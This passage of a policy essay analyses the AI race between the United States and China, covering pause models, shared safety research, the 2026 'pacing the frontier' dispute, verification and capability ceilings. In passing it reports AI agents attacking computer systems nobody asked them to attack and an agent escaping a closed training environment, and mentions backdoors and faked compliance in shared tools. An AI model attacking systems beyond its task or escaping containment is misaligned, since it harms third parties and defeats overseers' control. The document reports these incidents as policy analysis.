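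An agreement to share the benefits would address that motive. In the example with C = 5, A would keep the pause despite its 1 per cent risk if W fell below about 0.15, meaning that the loser of the contest got nearly as much as the winner. The agreement would have to still bind a winner whose AI was far more capable than anyone else's, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

### Sharing safety research

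A could also reduce the inequality by teaching B what it has learned. In Gan's model, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Suppose the leader pauses alone for a year, both countries then finish developing their AI, and neither can stop the other's AI from causing harm. The chance of catastrophe is then 94 per cent. It falls to 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, and to 47 per cent if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The leader therefore has good reason to share what it learns, even if it doesn't care about the follower.

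Sharing safety research can also make a rival more capable. How much of its advantage A should risk depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In a case where Roussel and colleagues' equal states are both racing, A's risk is 1 per cent, B's is 15 per cent, and A starts with a 50 per cent chance of winning. Sharing A's research would cut B's risk to 5 per cent. With C = 5, A benefits from sharing even if what B learns reduces A's chance of winning to 29 per cent. With C = 1, A benefits only if its chance stays above 45 per cent. As the danger seems to shrink, a state should become less willing to risk its lead to make its rival safer.

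Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked which kinds of joint research carry the least risk. They had four worries:

- The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere.
- It might help a rival catch up.
- It might reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks.
- It might give a rival the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

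They then applied these worries to four areas in which governments or researchers had begun to cooperate or proposed to.

| Area | What favours cooperation | What could go wrong | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | It can confirm claims about an AI or data centre without improving either | Inspectors could learn about security systems, or a rival could build in a way to fake compliance | Well suited |
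| Protocols and standards | They mostly write down what both sides already know | Countries could push for standards that favour their own companies | Well suited |
| Shared infrastructure | Common tools let researchers build on one another's work | The same tools and chips can serve capabilities research | Harder |
| Evaluations | They measure an AI rather than improve it | Methods for bringing out an AI's hidden abilities also make it more capable | Harder |

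Methods for evaluating a model can also improve its performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers discover the most it can do, but it also improves the model's answers for anyone who uses the instruction. Verification is easier to confine to its purpose. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified cameras of an agreed sharpness. They suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws, to guard against backdoors.

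The two areas Bucknall and colleagues favour, verification and common standards, would help with secret breaches more than with unequal alignment. Cheaper verification makes Gan's agreement last longer, and common standards could specify what a developer must show before it resumes work. But B would not learn from either how to align its AI. Bucknall and colleagues did not assess alignment techniques as a separate area, though they suggest that states could share methods that reliably reduce global risk and reveal nothing sensitive.

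In the early 1960s, the United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival by giving the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The links made Soviet weapons safer without making them more powerful. Alignment research is often harder to separate from capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes the model both safer and more useful. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, finds that a fund for alignment research could even speed up a race if enough of the work also improved capabilities.

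If A hides its methods, the danger stays unequal because B's AI remains unsafe, and B cannot check whether A's confidence is justified. But showing B the evidence might also show it how to copy A's work. The Oxford report on verification describes a partial solution, a data centre that both countries have checked and that can run computations without exposing private data. B could perhaps confirm there that A's AI had passed a test without obtaining the AI itself, but it would still have to trust that the test could detect a concealed failure.

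For American companies, the AI Futures Project proposes reserving some computing power for safety research and publishing the results. A company that used this share for capabilities work would pay for the work alone, while its competitors got the benefit. However, researchers would then avoid experimenting on secret, up-to-date systems, which might make their work less useful. Plan A goes further by letting the two countries see all of each other's AI research, an idea that *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the "beating heart" of the plan. The AI Futures Project is less keen on the United States opening all its research alone.

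Sharing could also weaken the pause. Gan estimates that matched safety research extends cooperation because it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third, but only while both countries comply. In the model, a follower that breaks the agreement returns to its own, slower safety programme, but in reality it would keep what it had learned. If that knowledge also made a secret advance and an open race a third less dangerous, Gan's formulas would require a response window of 12.6 months. That is more than the follower's 12-month catch-up time allows on the first day, so the agreement would never begin. Cutting those other risks by only about 9 per cent would cancel the benefit of matched research.

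A state that broke the pause would find it hard to keep some safety measures. Alexander says that Plan A relies at first on keeping AIs in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. A state that moved its work to a secret site would lose that monitoring, so the monitoring makes the pause less dangerous without making it safer to break.

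## The dispute over slowing AI and losing the lead, July to December 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures a day later, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wanted the American government to help build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", a line that Leicht and Singer (2026) quote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

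Critics called the signers naive about China and asked why the industry needed the US government's help to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in both complaints. But the second has a fairly simple answer, because a company that stops alone loses ground to those that continue.

### The September calls to slow down

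On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further six days later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

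- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei said that pacing meant giving companies time to make their models safe and evaluators time to confirm it, and did not mean halting training. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would not require "sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

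That last claim depends heavily on what China does. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for alignment work, but the AI Futures Project had estimated the American lead at four to eight months. If American developers fell a year behind their own schedule and Chinese developers kept to theirs, China would lead by four to eight months. Amodei also wanted tighter controls on chip exports, which would slow China even without an agreement.

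Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and added that pacing did not mean stopping, as Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. A slowdown that kept the companies in their existing positions would have suited Anthropic better than its rivals, yet Altman and Musk still supported the idea. Their support committed them to little while nobody had set a limit.

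### What Washington and Beijing objected to

The American government had already rejected a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), published three days before Amodei's essay, quoted the Treasury's position: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the companies should be accountable for what they made but that the country had to stay ahead.

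Johnson argued against a moratorium, which would stop development, whereas Amodei had proposed only slowing it. But Amodei shared Johnson's worry about rivals, and told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

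The Chinese government objected for a different reason. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI. Two days later Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported for Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, that Chinese experts thought Amodei and the officials who disagreed with him both wanted to keep China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a country struggling to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He did not expect any American company to slow down. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking, in which Americans assume that others would treat them as they would treat others.

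Karpf and Ma had made similar points about who was asking for the slowdown, one about a company and the other about a country. Chinese suspicion of such proposals predated Amodei's essay. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a May 2026 Townhall column, describes an exchange in which the columnist reminded someone in Beijing that the superpowers took over a decade to build up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The person replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

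If inspectors could guarantee that China slowed down exactly as much as the United States, that would answer the Treasury's objection but not Ma's. The Treasury assumes that China won't slow down as much, and fears complying alone, which is the "sucker" payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. Ma objects that even if both countries honoured a slowdown, the United States would still be in front and China would have given up its chance to overtake. His objection is closer to what Grieco meant by relative gains, although Ma also expected the Americans to cheat.

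### How both sides can expect to lose

American and Chinese officials both treated a slowdown as a relative loss, although between two states one side's relative loss is the other's gain. One reason is that they had different slowdowns in mind. The first two steps of Amodei's plan apply only to companies in democratic countries, so an American who doubts that the third will ever happen expects only the United States to slow down. A Chinese official who considers the third step together with the chip controls sees a plan to keep China in second place permanently.

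They could also disagree about the same slowdown if they expected different things to happen without it. The figures here are illustrative and start from an American lead of six months.

| American lead in two years' time | As Washington expects | As Beijing expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 12 months | None |
| Both slow down equally | 6 months | 6 months |
| Only the United States slows down | None | China leads by 12 months |

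Washington expects to lead by 6 months with the deal and 12 without it. Beijing expects to trail by 6 months with the deal and draw level without it. Each therefore sees the deal as a loss of 6 months, but would welcome it if it believed the other's forecast. The relative gains no longer sum to zero because the two governments measure them against different forecasts, at least one of which must be wrong.

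There was some evidence for both. If AI speeds up AI research, as Amodei said it had begun to, the leader may pull further away. But Qi cited a Stanford report of a 2.7 per cent performance gap between the best American and Chinese models, and JPMorgan's view that Chinese models released over the summer came close to the American frontier. No official on either side published a forecast like the ones in the table, so this explanation is an inference from what they said about the race.

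*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that Americans who think pacing would let China win overestimate what Beijing can do, much as their predecessors overestimated Soviet missiles. If Vagle is right, the United States can slow down with little risk of being overtaken, and better information about China's capabilities might remove that objection to pacing. But it might also strengthen China's objection, because a China that is far behind has even more reason to dislike an agreement that keeps it there.

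The size of the danger matters too. Suppose each government values the extra safety from a joint slowdown at 4 units and expects to lose six months of position. A government that values each month at half a unit gains 4 − 3 = 1 from the deal and agrees. One that values each month at a whole unit gets 4 − 6 = −2 and refuses. If the danger grew until the extra safety was worth 8, both would agree. Singer similarly thinks Beijing's rejection reflected geopolitics and may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

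### What the two governments agreed

By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Donald Trump's next meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). They met in Washington later that month. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's account of the results. A day later, both governments confirmed part of that account, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which reported no major breakthrough. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

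Trump travelled to China again on 18 November (McFaul, *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, 2026) and met Xi in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) compares the two governments' descriptions of the meeting, and Voice of America reported Bessent's description.

| Point | Who announced it |
|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments |
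| Faster work on military crisis communications (September) | Both governments |
| A dialogue on "super intelligence", and the use of that term (September) | The White House |
| A need for some "joint guardrails" on AI (November) | Trump, without details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" (November) | The Chinese government |
| Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI (November) | Bessent, but no written statement from the talks |

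The last point would go further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* treats that agreement as a modest precedent but one worth building on. An understanding that only one side has described gives the two governments less to build on, because neither can hold the other to unwritten terms.

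None of these points limits what either country may develop. The incident channel is the firmest of them, and neither side falls behind by agreeing to it. A warning about an escaped AI system helps the country that receives it without weakening the sender, so even a government with a very high k could accept the channel.

The dispute therefore shows relative gains, along with the fear of cheating, getting in the way of reaching an agreement. It cannot show how a pause falls apart, since the two countries had no joint pause in place. It also cannot show what happens when a shared threat recedes, because the danger seemed to the people building AI to be growing.

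The dispute might still offer evidence on the reverse case, in which a growing danger should make relative gains matter less. The developers' behaviour fits that, because rivals who had been racing one another called for common rules after their own systems went wrong. The American government's behaviour does not fit, but Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity, and a danger that a government does not believe in can hardly change how much it minds a rival's gains. It would be a better test if officials in both countries accepted that the danger was serious. If they then objected to a slowdown as strongly as before, that would count against the hypothesis.

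### Pressure, compensation and inspection

On 6 October, Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) that China will not accept a pacing agreement that puts it permanently in second place. They concluded that the United States should be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

The threat works by making it worse for China to refuse a deal. A government could restrict trade in general, which would hurt China's economy if it refused, or restrict the supply of chips, which would also change the forecast behind China's objection. In the earlier table, Beijing expects to catch up in two years if nobody slows down. If a tighter chip embargo would leave it nine months behind instead, a deal that holds the gap at six months would leave it three months better off. This only works if China would accept second place to avoid a worse outcome.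 If it would not, the threat has to come with terms that let China catch up, which are the terms American officials would like least.

China can also resist. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, which is about trade rather than AI, reports that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. China had also refused most of the H200 chips that Washington offered to sell it. And a threat to stifle Chinese AI looks much like the containment that the experts in Global Times said was behind the talk of slowing down.

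A threat is useful in bargaining only if the United States would lift it in return for an agreement. Amodei wants talks with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which rules out that exchange. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, presents American policy as a choice between dealing with China and enforcing the controls strictly. Washington had already used some of the pressure when it imposed the November restrictions without asking for a slowdown in return. Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would not reimpose the controls once China had slowed down, which is the commitment problem Fearon described.

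Compensation would be friendlier, and the two governments gave a small example at the September summit of the kind of bargain they can manage. They agreed to more favourable tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Because the amounts were equal and the goods had to be "non-sensitive", neither side gained much relative to the other. China also agreed to import American coal.

Benefits of that kind seem unlikely to make up for second place in AI. If AI determines which country is stronger, lower tariffs would leave China richer but still exposed. More chips would be better compensation, but they would speed up the development that the agreement was meant to slow. Atkinson (2026), in *Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question*, wants Trump to ask whether each deal strengthens or weakens China's "national power industries", especially relative to America's. This is almost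 purely a test of relative gains, and most things valuable enough to win China's consent would fail it. Medical discoveries might pass. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and a share in the cures would be worth a great deal to China without strengthening its army much.

The July signers wanted verification first, and Amodei made it the first step of his plan. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei reported that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

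These measures might answer Ma's charge that American companies would keep running while asking others to stop. Evaluators could show Beijing that a company had slowed down if they published their findings. But the Treasury would need to know about laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou, and evaluators in San Francisco cannot tell it anything about them. Singer says that the science of verification is at an early stage and that it isn't clear what is technically possible or would be most useful. Waiting for that science to develop also takes time, and Amodei worried that there might be less than a year.

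Even good verification would do little to ease China's fear of a joint slowdown, and might make it worse if Beijing learned that the gap was wider than it had thought.

Leicht points out that companies have not agreed on what a company that paced its AI development would do differently, and that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop them from coordinating. A government that believes slowing down would help China would have a reason to use the law this way.

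### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The post also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and said countries had a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

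OpenAI argued that without shared rules, careful companies fall behind. It had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI's proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a comment titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

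OpenAI suggested perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. During the first stage of training, a model learns to assign probabilities to what might come next in a passage. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.5 gives a perplexity of about 4.5, as though the model were choosing among four or five equally likely continuations. Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures in November, and suggested that each company promise not to cross common limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

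Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but argued that as a limit it would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning. Loss does not measure this second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two companies could therefore stop at the same loss and still end up with very different capabilities if one then did ten times as much reinforcement learning.

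Grieco called the choice of measure the politics of metrics, and here that choice could decide who gains. A limit on loss would favour whichever company was better at the second stage. Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning would be just as sound if OpenAI had made it. Anthropic was ahead in the autumn and may have had an interest in finding fault with a follower's proposed ceiling, but it had also called for pacing while it was in the lead.

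A ceiling also divides the gains differently from an equal reduction in speed. If everyone slows down by the same proportion, the order stays the same, which is what the Chinese experts complained about. Under a ceiling, the leader reaches the limit first and has to wait. If it gets there in January and needs nine months to show that its safeguards are good enough, a rival six months behind will catch up in July. Beijing would therefore have less reason to object to a ceiling, and Washington more, even if everyone complied.

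Who leads next depends on safety work, because the first developer to satisfy the evaluators may proceed while the others wait. If the rival's safeguards pass in August, the rival takes the lead. A follower that is good at alignment would therefore have much to gain from these limits, and the company or country it was about to overtake would have a strong motive to dispute its safety evidence.
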